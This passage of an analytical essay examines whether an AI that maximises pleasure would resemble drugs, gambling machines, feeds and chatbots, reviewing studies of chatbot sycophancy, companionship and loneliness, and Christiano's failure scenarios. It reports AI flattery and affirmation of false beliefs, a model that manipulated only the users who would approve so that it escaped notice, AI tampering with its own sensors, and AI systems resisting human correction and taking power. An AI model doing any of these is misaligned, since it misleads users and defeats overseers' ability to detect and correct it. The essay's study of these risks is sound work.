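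In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller explanation, a week after the update, was an early assessment by an interested party. OpenAI published no experiment separating the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of other changes, such as a different use of memory, and no estimate of how many users were harmed. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back future releases if a model's behaviour looked wrong, even when users liked it.

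Outsiders could see the flattery and complain about it, and the company could stop it within days by undoing the change. The selective behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced would have been much harder to spot, because 98 per cent of users would have seen nothing unusual.

### Why people approve of flattery

Sycophancy is common among chatbots, and GPT-4o was an extreme case. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The test cases included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of these posts.

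Cheng and colleagues had 800 people chat with an AI about a real conflict in their own lives. Half got a version that took their side about as readily as commercial chatbots do, and the other half got a version that did not. After eight exchanges, the first group rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than the second group did, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported that the first group rated their chatbot's replies 9 per cent higher in quality.

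The study compared an agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one, so some of the difference may have arisen because the less agreeable chatbot changed people's minds, rather than because the agreeable one hardened them. The researchers asked people about their intentions straight after the chat and did not follow up to see whether they apologised. The "dependence" in the title is mostly a stated willingness to use the chatbot again, which is far weaker than continuing despite harm and a wish to stop.

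People liked being told they were right, and nothing in these results suggests that they used the chatbots compulsively without enjoying them. The harm comes later, as it does with the cheerful music a slot machine plays after a disguised loss, but here it may fall on somebody other than the user.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They used software to flag conversations in which Claude might leave users with false beliefs, or make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, Claude had assured people that they were prophets or victims of organised stalking.

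In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk. A model trained on those ratings would learn to produce more such conversations. The risk may not be why people approved. The flagged conversations were mostly about personal matters such as relationships, and people may rate a chat about their marriage more warmly than one about a software fault. But Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the riskier reply.

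In about 50 cases, people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. Some wrote, "It wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before they sent the message could not have reflected that regret. In about 50 other cases, people acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had supported. Most of them still believed it, so even a much later rating would have been favourable.

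A few conversations look more like addiction. Some people asked Claude what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first, and kept returning after saying they meant to manage alone. Sharma and colleagues saw only single conversations, so they could not tell how long this went on or how it ended.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether wanting and liking diverge. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who chatted with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A second group of 1,506 had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

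The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship. Friendlier versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. The researchers altered the model's internal workings rather than giving it written instructions, because users can often override instructions by asking the chatbot to behave differently. As a language model processes text, it turns each piece into a long list of numbers. Kirk and colleagues worked out another list, called a steering vector. Adding it to the model's numbers made the model friendlier, and subtracting it made the model colder.

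The researchers set the dose by multiplying the vector by one of five numbers: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as Meta had trained it, and at 1 it was most eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each person to a setting and to a type of conversation, with half discussing their feelings and personal lives and half debating government policy.

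At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the friendly versions still led, but by only 4 points. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a loss of appeal through familiarity, but that explains only part of the change. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points in all, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 per session, or nearly 4 points, as people got used to them.

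Each week, people rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose in every group, by about 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster among people with friendlier versions. Averaged over the month, it was 6 points higher among people with friendly versions, who were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. This resembles the way a recommender system might change its users' tastes, although nobody had trained the chatbot to do it.

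Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a setting of 0.5, and people found the most relationship-seeking version less appealing. A company that adjusted its chatbot to maximise engagement would therefore stop at a moderate setting. Many companies may already be close to it. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking and found that the typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28.

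The friendly versions did not make people measurably better or worse off. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, users of the friendly and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. This rules out a difference as large as the 0.06 that people gained by leaving Facebook. On loneliness and social connection, users of the friendly versions did better by 0.04, which could easily be chance. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a friendly version, but this benefit shrank over the month.

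The topic of conversation had a slightly larger effect. People who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy debaters were better off than that group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed. But the study did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions, so the comparison with the one-session group is weaker evidence.

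The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so participants may have been responding to its agreement as much as to its friendliness. On a test of flattery, the model's score rose from 37 per cent at a setting of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than participants experienced.

### Whether the trial measured wanting

Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting and liking diverged, as incentive sensitisation predicts for drugs. But their main measure of wanting was the single statement about sadness, and being sad that something is ending is different from feeling drawn to have more of it. A person may be sad when a holiday ends because they enjoyed it, and a compulsive gambler may be relieved when the casino closes. The timing is another reason for caution, because most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot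 for good.

As another measure of attachment, the trial asked people whether they wished to talk to the AI between sessions. This is closer to wanting, but the researchers combined it with a question about acting on the AI's advice. The friendly versions raised the combined score by less than 3 points. At the end, people could also choose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. But people with friendly versions were not significantly more likely to do so than people with cold ones, because the coldest version also drew many goodbyes. Politeness or curiosity could explain some of the goodbyes.

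The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell over the month.

| Liking of the chatbot | Sadness at parting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

The 23 per cent whose sadness rose as their liking fell changed in the direction expected of addiction. But even a slight fall in ratings counted as liking the chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 11 people who discussed their feelings with a friendly chatbot, rather than debating policy with a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. Together with the odds they report, that implies that about 18 per cent of those who debated policy with a cold chatbot also showed it. Few people can have become addicted to such a chatbot, so much of the 23 per cent probably reflects chance or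 the approaching end of the study.

The largest group liked the chatbot more and were sadder to lose it, as happens in most good relationships. Ninety-three per cent of participants agreed that they had enjoyed taking part.

Kirk's participants earned £12 an hour for turning up every weekday, so their attendance is weak evidence of how much they wanted to talk to the chatbot. A stronger test would leave it available outside the paid sessions and record how often people opened it. The trial gives good evidence that friendliness makes a chatbot harder to part with and has no measurable benefit for people's mental health within a month, but much weaker evidence that it makes people want something they no longer enjoy.

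Reports from outside the laboratory also describe distress at losing a chatbot. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users of AI companions (chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner) grieved when an update changed their companion's personality. Their grief shows that the companion mattered to them, but not whether they had been enjoying its company or merely depending on it. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the research does not establish a behavioural addiction.

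### Loneliness

A lonely person who talks to a chatbot may feel better, but may also spend less time trying to make friends. Studies have found signs of both, largely because they measured different things.

The most favourable results come from measuring people right before and after a chat. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week. Loneliness fell after each session, and on most days it was lower than in a comparison group that did not use the chatbot. The chatbot helped more than people had expected. But loneliness fell over the week in the comparison group too, so some of the improvement probably came from being in a study. The analysis also left out everyone who missed a day, and people who found the chatbot useless may have been the most likely to drop out.

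A trial at the University of British Columbia measured students' loneliness at the start and end of two weeks. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) reports that Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues recruited nearly 300 first-term students. Some texted a new student they didn't know, others chatted daily with an AI companion that the researchers had designed to be as supportive as possible, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely than the journal writers. The two trials are compatible if chatting with a chatbot lifts people's mood for an hour or so and changes nothing else, whereas texting a fellow student can lead to a friendship.

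Longer studies have found an association between chatbots and loneliness, but it is hard to establish which causes the other. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), followed 981 people for four weeks as they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Those who used it more tended to end up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not how long people spent, so those who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to spend longer. Adam Moen's *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), a review on the website of an app company, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and lonelier people also turned to chatbots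 more.

In a paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Yutong Zhang and colleagues found that the people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few friends. People confide more when they are in trouble, so this pattern would appear even if the chatbot were doing them some good. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) nevertheless takes it as evidence that confiding in a machine does harm.

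*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that avoids this difficulty by taking chatbots away. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked more than thirty AI assistants on their computers, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group were 0.10 standard deviations less lonely, met more people in person and felt better supported. Their general mood and well-being did not change, and they worked about as many hours as before.

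About 84 per cent of these people used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, not as a companion. In written answers, some said they had started asking friends, relatives and colleagues the questions they would normally have put to the AI. A chatbot can therefore replace some human contact without flattery or craving, simply because it is quicker than asking a colleague. The effect did not depend on how much time people normally spent with AI each day, which also counts against addiction as the explanation.

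The result needs to be replicated. Participants knew which group they were in and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A hint of this appeared in the follow-up two weeks later, when people in the two-week group reported using AI much less than the others, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. The two-week group still reported being less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, though nearly a third of the original participants did not answer that survey.

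## What the cases predict about a powerful AI that maximises pleasure

These are the answers to the five background questions for each of the five cases.

| Case | Quantity optimised | Who or what optimised it | Wanting and liking | Share captured | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | A scientific result or relief of symptoms | Surgeons and researchers, by hand | Wanting rose strongly at many sites; few people clearly felt pleasure | Too few patients to say | Doctors and relatives |
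| Drugs | Sales | Chemists and dealers, with the same product for everyone | Wanting grows; liking often stays high | From 9% of people who try cannabis to 68% for nicotine | Users, doctors and governments |
| Gambling machines | Time on device and takings | Engineers and casino managers, by hand | A strong urge to go on, with some pleasure or relief | 0.2–0.3% of people a year, counting all gambling | Players and regulators |
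| Feeds | Engagement | Learning software, for each user | People use them more but like them only slightly better | No good estimate | Users, companies and courts |
| Chatbots | Approval, among other signals | Learning software, for each user | Friendly versions lost some appeal while sadness at parting grew | No good estimate | Users and companies |

None of these people were trying to maximise pleasure, and none of the programs were designed to. Companies mostly chose quantities they could record and earn money from. *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that watch time and session length directly determine how many advertisements are shown, while the number of clicks on each video does not. Someone who keeps watching in a bad mood sees as many advertisements as someone who is delighted.

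The cases give much better evidence of strong wanting than of lasting bliss. Heroin causes real euphoria, but it soon wears off. The closest case to a happy wirehead is a man whose brainstem electrode replaced his pain with deep pleasure, and he is only one patient.

### A meal, an app and an electrode

Suppose a machine can give someone one of three things for an hour. The numbers are invented, and nobody has built the electrode, which would act only on the hedonic hotspots.

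| Option | Liking | Wanting |
|---|---|---|
| Good meal | 2 | 2 |
| Compulsive app | −1 | 10 |
| Hotspot electrode | 10 | 0 |

If the AI's score depends on what people do, it picks the app, because people go back to the app most. The electrode comes last, since nobody would make an effort to keep it running. If the score depends on pleasure itself, the AI picks the electrode and the app comes last, so it doesn't serve the meal under either score.

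Today's cases are mostly evidence about joyless compulsion, which is what the app produces. Any harm from the electrode would have to come from what its owner loses.

An electrode that produced pleasure without increasing wanting would not draw people away from their work or friends. Someone with this electrode could feel pleasure of 10 out of 10 all day while cooking dinner and arguing with the neighbours. But an AI that maximised only pleasure would remove any part of that person's life, presumably including the arguments, if doing so increased their total pleasure. They could end up with nothing but pleasure because the AI had removed everything else, whereas Olds's rats ignored food themselves to keep pressing the lever.

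It is tempting to hope that a machine with a partly accurate measure would settle on the meal. Suppose its score mixes the two quantities:

score = w × wanting + (1 − w) × liking

The meal scores 2 whatever the value of w, the app scores 11w − 1, and the electrode scores 10 − 10w. The app scores highest when w is above about 0.52, and the electrode does when w is below that. As designers improve the measure, the machine's choice switches directly from one extreme to the other, without the meal ever being chosen.

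A much better meal, scoring 6 for both liking and wanting, would rank first when w is between 0.4 and about 0.64. So an imperfect measure can rank ordinary pleasures first, but only while the alternatives are not too extreme. A more capable machine could find or build more extreme ones.

### Pleasure still has to be measured

Designers of an AI that maximises pleasure would need a way to detect pleasure. They could ask people how they feel, film their faces or scan their brains, but all of these readings could rise without people feeling any pleasure, especially if the AI learned to raise them directly.

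Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues that problems of this kind will get worse as AI improves. Christiano, who helped invent the training of chatbots on human ratings, observes that trial and error works well for goals that people can check quickly. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. This method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good.

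Christiano lists similar pairs, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or improving a person's reported life satisfaction and helping them live a good life. The first goal in each pair is already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can. Christiano therefore expects easily measured goals to increasingly shape society, while people's own ideas about the future they want gradually lose influence.

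Christiano imagines millions of systems that pursue profit, approval or low crime figures, but the argument also applies to a pleasure-maximising AI, because reported happiness is easy to measure and felt happiness is not. Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a related point in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports them as saying that training on people's ratings gives an AI an incentive to get a high score, which is different from teaching it to help.

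Christiano also warned, in an earlier essay, that an AI judged by its sensors can succeed either by making good things happen or by controlling what reaches the sensors. The second is often easier because faking good readings has to satisfy fewer constraints than making good things happen. An AI that measured pleasure with a brain scanner could make people happy or tamper with the scanner. If it found an easy way to produce the right pattern of brain activity, it might fill the world with people who feel nothing but whose scans show ecstasy.

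The researcher Carl Shulman quoted that warning in the comments under Christiano's post and asked whether he still believed it. Christiano replied that people would probably avoid the most overt failures of this type for a long time, because most ways of corrupting a sensor involve half-finished stages in which a weaker AI could spot the tampering and give the behaviour a low score. He expected this defence to break down eventually.

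That is a good reason to doubt that a pleasure-maximising AI would begin by tampering with its own instruments, but it is less reassuring about mistakes in the measure itself. If nobody knows which brain activity amounts to pleasure, a weaker AI that checks the results can't spot such a mistake any better than the designers can, and the data show no sign of tampering.

### Changing people instead of their circumstances

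An AI designed to make people enjoy their lives more could improve their circumstances or alter the people themselves. *Wireheading Done Right*, a 2016 essay from the blog Qualia Computing, gives a reason to expect the second. It argues that good and bad events have little long-term effect on happiness because mood drifts back to a personal set point, which is higher in some people than in others.

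The essay draws on a mathematical model by Oravecz, Tuerlinckx and Vandekerckhove that treats the set point as a "home base" towards which mood returns. A much simplified version, without chance events, is:

mood next week = mood this week + 0.5 × (home base − mood this week)

Suppose a holiday lifts someone 4 points above their home base, and the gain halves each week, to 2 points, then 1, then half a point, and so on. Adding up the points for every week gives a total of 8. Raising the home base by one point adds about 51 in the first year and 52 in every year after that. To match that, the AI would have to arrange more than six such holidays a year.

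Under the same model, the AI also has some reason to improve the world. A problem that knocks half a point off someone's mood every week, such as a painful back, holds them one point below their home base. Curing it does as much good as raising the base by a point. The AI would presumably do whichever took fewer resources. It would have to deal with each kind of problem separately, whereas one drug or gene therapy might raise the home base of everybody who took it.

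Carroll's simulated recommender gained clicks by making users' tastes more predictable. A pleasure-maximising AI would have a similar incentive to make people easier to please, even if it measured pleasure perfectly. This incentive doesn't depend on engagement, so it carries over better than most lessons from feeds.

One proposed safeguard, which *Constructive Alignment* (2026) calls bounded influence, is to limit how far and how fast a system may change what people want. Like Carroll's penalty, it measures how far someone's preferences move from what they would have been under a baseline such as minimal intervention. The paper acknowledges that the right baseline varies with culture and stage of life.

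The paper's measure could detect the effect of a feed that shortens attention spans by serving quick, exciting videos, which is the paper's example. But if it compares how people rank their options, it would miss a change in their baseline level of pleasure. Someone who came to enjoy everything twice as much would still rank their options in the same order, so the measured distance would be zero.

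People can also defend themselves against recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations closely, but it models some "reactive" users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their tastes. In the model, users who adapt their resistance over time drift less than those who always resist to the same degree. This defence depends on receiving a suggestion and being free to turn it down, as a person can with a video. They would have no such chance if an AI altered their brain chemistry without asking.

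### Approval in the first week

In the month-long chatbot trial, people at first found the friendly versions more engaging, but most of that lead faded. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the brief ratings that companies use for training overestimate how much people will approve of friendly behaviour later. People never rated the friendly versions as more helpful, so it was their charm that misled people at first.

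Any system that learns from quick judgements could mistakenly favour what gives people more pleasure at first over what gives them more in total. Suppose one way of entertaining people gives them 8 points of pleasure in the first month and one point less each month until it gives none, while another gives a steady 5 points a month. The first looks much better after a month, but after a year it has produced 36 points and the second has produced 60.

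An AI with lifetime pleasure as its goal would choose the steady option if it could work out that this option gives more pleasure overall. But learning by trial and error what makes a whole life pleasant would take a lifetime, and no company will wait that long for training data, so the designers would have to rely on short trials and predictions. A capable AI might predict very well how people get used to things, which would solve the problem if lifetime pleasure really were its goal. If it had instead learned to earn high ratings this week, a better understanding of people would only help it get those ratings.

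Kirk and colleagues also see a reason for optimism in their results. People came to like the colder chatbots more over the month, so a company that waited a few weeks before asking for ratings would get different results. Waiting is easy with chatbots, but it would be much less useful where the damage takes ten years to appear.

### Comedowns and tolerance

A casino earns money while the gambler sits at the machine, and it loses no money if he lies awake afterwards. An AI that added up pleasure over a whole life would include the sleepless night in its total, so it would have good reason to avoid comedowns, withdrawal and debt. It would also have reason to keep people fed and healthy, because a wirehead who starves, like the man in Niven's story, loses decades of pleasure.

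This removes much of what makes addiction seem frightening, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI would look after any particular person. If the goal is total human pleasure, and making a new happy person takes fewer resources than keeping an existing one alive, the AI has no reason to prefer the existing person.

*Wireheading Done Right* treats tolerance as an engineering problem rather than a barrier that would stop any machine from keeping people in bliss for long. It describes methamphetamine and heroin addiction as failed attempts at wireheading by people who ignored tolerance and the low that follows each high.

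The essay distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Stimulants, exercise and anticipation bring a fast kind. Opioids, massage and hugs bring a slow kind. Meditation, philosophy and psychedelic drugs sometimes bring what it calls spiritual euphoria. It proposes rewiring the brain so that each kind temporarily dulls itself and makes another easier to reach.

Leona and Link, an imaginary couple with this wiring, wake up full of energy and work hard. They spend the afternoon in strange, creative states of mind, and in the evening they relax into something like a heroin high. They never crave more of what they have, because something equally good is always about to replace it. The design keeps a form of tolerance because it moves them from one pleasure to the next.

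According to the essay, nobody knows how to build this. When it was written, nobody had invented safeguards against the fast kind of euphoria, which reinforces whatever a person is doing at the time. Antidepressants can soften the low after a high, but they often blunt the high as well. The essay predicts that the genetic engineering will take billions of dollars and that researchers will still be experimenting in the coming centuries. It also warns that a whole generation could be "lost" to a single kind of euphoria first. A powerful AI might shorten the work, but that is a guess about the AI's abilities.

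The evidence in *Wireheading Done Right* that bliss can last is also weak. The essay states that stimulating the nucleus accumbens with current gives a pleasure that never fades, and Turchin and the coauthor similarly write that electrical stimulation escapes tolerance because it acts on neurons directly. But the depressed patients with electrodes in the accumbens showed no sign of enjoying the current, and the rats' hours of pressing show at most that their wanting did not fade. The essay concedes that mice and some people will stimulate themselves as often as they can and neglect food and sleep. It adds that people usually feel compelled to do this only when they are suffering.

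Even if the engineering worked, Leona and Link would be a poor guide to what a pleasure-maximising AI would turn people into. According to the essay, wireheads need to stay productive because they have to earn a living, and otherwise competitors who care nothing about pleasure will crowd them out. An AI that fed and protected everyone would remove that pressure. If the evening state turned out to be the most pleasant of the three and the AI could stop it from fading, the AI would have no reason to let Leona leave that state.

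The argument makes it plausible that people could feel intense pleasure without craving it. But it gives no reason to expect that an AI would leave them with jobs and friends, because in the essay those come from economic necessity.

### How many people a stronger system would capture

Most people who gamble, drink or use social media do not become addicted, but we can infer little from this about how many would become addicted to a stronger product.

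Suppose people's resistance to a product follows a bell curve, and today's version captures only the 2.3 per cent of people whose resistance is more than two standard deviations below average. If each new version overcomes one more standard deviation of resistance, the share rises to 16 per cent, then 50, then 84. Someone who had seen only the first version would not know that the third would capture half the population.

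The American opioid crisis is a partial example. Turchin and a coauthor report that yearly deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids grew from thousands in the 2000s to tens of thousands in the 2010s, and they attribute this partly to more powerful drugs. But deaths are a poor measure of how many people became addicted, because dealers mixed fentanyl, a very strong opioid, into heroin, which killed people who were already addicted.

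The bell curve also depends on the assumption that a stronger product has the same effects as a weaker one, only larger. The chatbot trial is evidence against that. Kirk and colleagues point out that with most addictions, a larger dose tends to deepen dependence. Yet people found the most relationship-seeking chatbot less appealing than a moderately friendly one, and became less attached to it, which is the opposite of what a straight line through the milder doses would have predicted. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop in appeal and attachment to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

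But the researchers varied only one feature of the chatbot. A system that maximised attachment would keep that feature at its most effective level and look for something else to change, such as the chatbot's memory, its voice or the time of day when it sends a message. Backfiring limits one technique, but it limits the system as a whole only if every other technique backfires too. A four-week study of five versions of one chatbot cannot show whether they all do.

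Both the reassuring and the alarming figures are weak evidence about an AI that installs hotspot electrodes. Products capture people by attracting them, so it matters how many can resist. An electrode that produces no wanting attracts nobody, so the number of people who ended up with one would depend on whether the AI asked for consent and accepted refusals.

### Music and cooking

The five cases are also a biased sample. Writers who want to warn about pleasure-maximising AI cite drugs, slot machines and feeds because these have hurt people. Cooks and musicians have been refining their work to please people for thousands of years, and their work rarely does serious harm. A fair sample of things people have optimised for pleasure would include cooking and music, along with gardens, novels and hot baths, and a much smaller share of it would have done serious harm.

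A restaurant that people don't enjoy soon loses its customers, so a cook gets fairly direct information about liking. The makers of slot machines and feeds instead track how much time and money people spend. If the products closest to being optimised for liking have the best record, that is evidence that pleasure is a safer target than engagement, as well as a reason to doubt the sample.

Food has caused harm, though. Turchin and a coauthor link the obesity epidemic to people stimulating their own reward systems with foods high in sugar and fat, and Yudkowsky makes a similar point with his candy bar example. The harm grew as companies replaced cooks. But those companies maximise sales, so the example can support either side. The harm may come from optimising food harder, or from optimising it for something other than enjoyment.

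Food and music also have natural limits, because diners get full and songs grow stale with repetition. A cook has to accept these limits, but an AI that could alter the brain might treat fullness and boredom as faults to correct. The good record of cooking would then no longer be relevant.

The same standard has to apply to the good cases and the bad ones, so if casinos are too weak and too different from a powerful AI to be evidence that it would be disastrous, kitchens cannot be evidence that it would be safe. A better study would start with a list of pleasures chosen without regard to how they turned out. For each one, researchers would record what its makers optimised and how hard, then measure the harm per user. If harm rose with the effort put into optimising liking, that would be evidence against pleasure as a target. The existing cases cannot provide this evidence because hardly any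 of them involve strong optimisation of liking.

### Whether people could still put a stop to it

So far, people have usually been able to correct the products that harmed them. Phone owners set time limits, Queensland banned deliberate near misses, a jury awarded damages against Meta and Google, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. Turchin and a coauthor write that societies generally either ban a new pleasure or accept a milder form of it, such as social drinking, but doubt that this can continue if new methods of producing pleasure arrive much faster than before.

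Christiano expects such corrections to work for a while. People notice that a proxy has failed, choose a better one and forbid the worst abuses. But as the economy grows more complicated, people can no longer judge without help whether a correction has worked. They hand that job to AI systems too, and those systems also pursue something easy to measure. For example, police who try to drive down complaints end up suppressing them and hiding their own failures. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Eventually the systems oppose any large attempt at reform, and people may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

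On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared these systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated all the work. People will not be able to reverse the changes once AIs that do not want the changes reversed do nearly all the work in the world.

A pleasure-maximising AI might meet even less resistance, since people who feel wonderful have little reason to complain. Regulators and companies often learn that a product is harmful because its users are unhappy. Someone with an electrode stimulating a pleasure hotspot in their brain would truthfully report feeling good, so regulators and companies would not get that warning.

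One answer to Christiano is that people are good at noticing when a calculation's result doesn't serve its purpose. When the mathematician George Dantzig had an early computer work out a diet for him, the first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. After several more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. But Dantzig could read the plan before he ate anything, whereas a feed or a chatbot acts on people directly, and its mistakes are seldom so easy to spot.

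A commenter under Christiano's post argues more carefully that a system that learns by trial and error has to get caught many times before it finds a deception that works. Told to reduce crime, it might begin by making the crime report form longer, and people would soon notice and stop it. After enough of these failures, they would know roughly how such systems go wrong. This argument is persuasive when the failures are public, but less so for a system like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which misbehaved only with the few users who would approve.

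Shulman doubted that the world would stay for long in the condition Christiano describes. He thought that if people have fairly trustworthy AI, they will use it to build better AI and to undo problems such as the manipulation of users for clicks. If they have already lost the power to undo such problems, they will go on to lose almost all control over the future. If Shulman is right, how closely a future AI resembles today's feeds matters much less than whether people can still correct it.

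In 2019 Christiano thought people would most likely solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe. He now sees severe risks within a year. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in November, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better ways of grading AI systems will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the answer themselves while they are rapidly improving one another. Christiano was speaking about AI in general, and the danger he had in mind was AI systems taking power, whatever their goals.

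In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman is more hopeful, despite his criticism of feeds. He writes that society "is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly", and expects people to learn from what goes wrong. He also predicts, without apparent alarm, that some people will choose to "plug in".

Altman's plans for OpenAI's own video app show how hard it is to apply the lesson of feeds. The app was supposed to help users achieve their long-term goals, but Altman wrote that if someone truly wanted to scroll through bad news and be angry, the company would help with that too. To follow this policy, the software would have to distinguish what users want on reflection from what they want on impulse.

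## Whether the harms of addiction count against pleasure as a goal

Hedonists about welfare would deplore most of the harm that addiction does. Someone who wakes up sick, spends the day finding money for heroin and feels normal for an hour after taking it has had little pleasure and a lot of pain. Hedonists can explain why this life is going badly by appealing only to pleasure and pain. The misery of addicts therefore cannot refute hedonism. A critic would need an example of someone who has a great deal of pleasure but whose life still goes badly.

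This gap is easy to miss because drugs have made people distrust intense pleasure. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* suggests that people may discount the pleasure of drugs only because drugs tend to make their users' lives worse overall. If so, the same distaste may put them off a wire that would have none of those effects.

Addiction is much better evidence against the view that whatever people choose is good for them than against pleasure as a goal. It is also a practical warning to anyone who tries to produce pleasure with a crude tool. A hedonist can accept both points and still hold that pleasure is the right goal.

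### Three people and three theories

Imagine an addict who takes a drug mainly to stop the craving and wishes to quit. A second person scrolls through a feed for two hours every night, is mildly amused, and regrets it afterwards. A third has an electrode that gives intense, lasting pleasure, and wants nothing else.

| Person | Hedonism | Preference satisfaction | Objective-list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
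| Miserable addict | Bad: pain outweighs pleasure | Bad, if the wish to quit counts for more than the daily craving | Bad: health, work and friendships suffer |
| Regretful scroller | Slightly bad, if something else would have been more enjoyable | Slightly bad, if considered wishes count for more than impulses | Slightly bad: the time could have gone to friends or learning |
| Contented wirehead | Very good | Good by present preferences, perhaps bad by earlier ones | Poor: pleasure is the only good thing in it |

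The preference theorist needs the "if" in the addict's case. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines injecting someone with a drug that gives no pleasure but makes them want another dose every morning. They have a lifetime's supply, so they always get it. If a theory simply adds up the strengths of satisfied desires, and each morning's desire has a strength of 10, then 50 years of injections would add 182,500 points to the person's life. Yet hardly anyone would think Parfit had benefited them.

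Parfit's remedy is to count only global preferences, which concern a person's life as a whole or a large part of it. Most people would prefer not to be addicted, even if the drug were free. The remedy therefore gives the right answer about the addict, but it does not help with the wirehead, whose global preference is to keep the wire.

Hedonists have weaker grounds for objecting to scrolling than people's regret about it suggests. The people who were paid to cut their phone use reported no clear change in happiness, so by a hedonist's standard most of the minutes they cut had done them little good or harm.

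The three theories disagree sharply only about the wirehead. Since nobody has met one, philosophers have had to rely on imaginary cases.

### Nozick's experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) describes a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that they think and feel they are writing a great novel or making a friend. The person chooses two years of experiences from a large library, forgets being in the tank, and comes out briefly to choose the next two years. Others can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after them. In his 1989 version, people enter for life.

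If nothing matters except how life feels from the inside, there is no good reason to refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. Nozick expected most people to refuse anyway. He thought that people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. He called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, he objected that the machine confines people to a world no deeper than what people can build.

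Nozick then imagined two more machines to supply what the experience machine lacked. A "transformation machine" could first turn the user into the sort of person they would like to be, and a "result machine" could bring about in the real world whatever the user would have achieved. He still thought something was missing, because the machines would be living people's lives for them.

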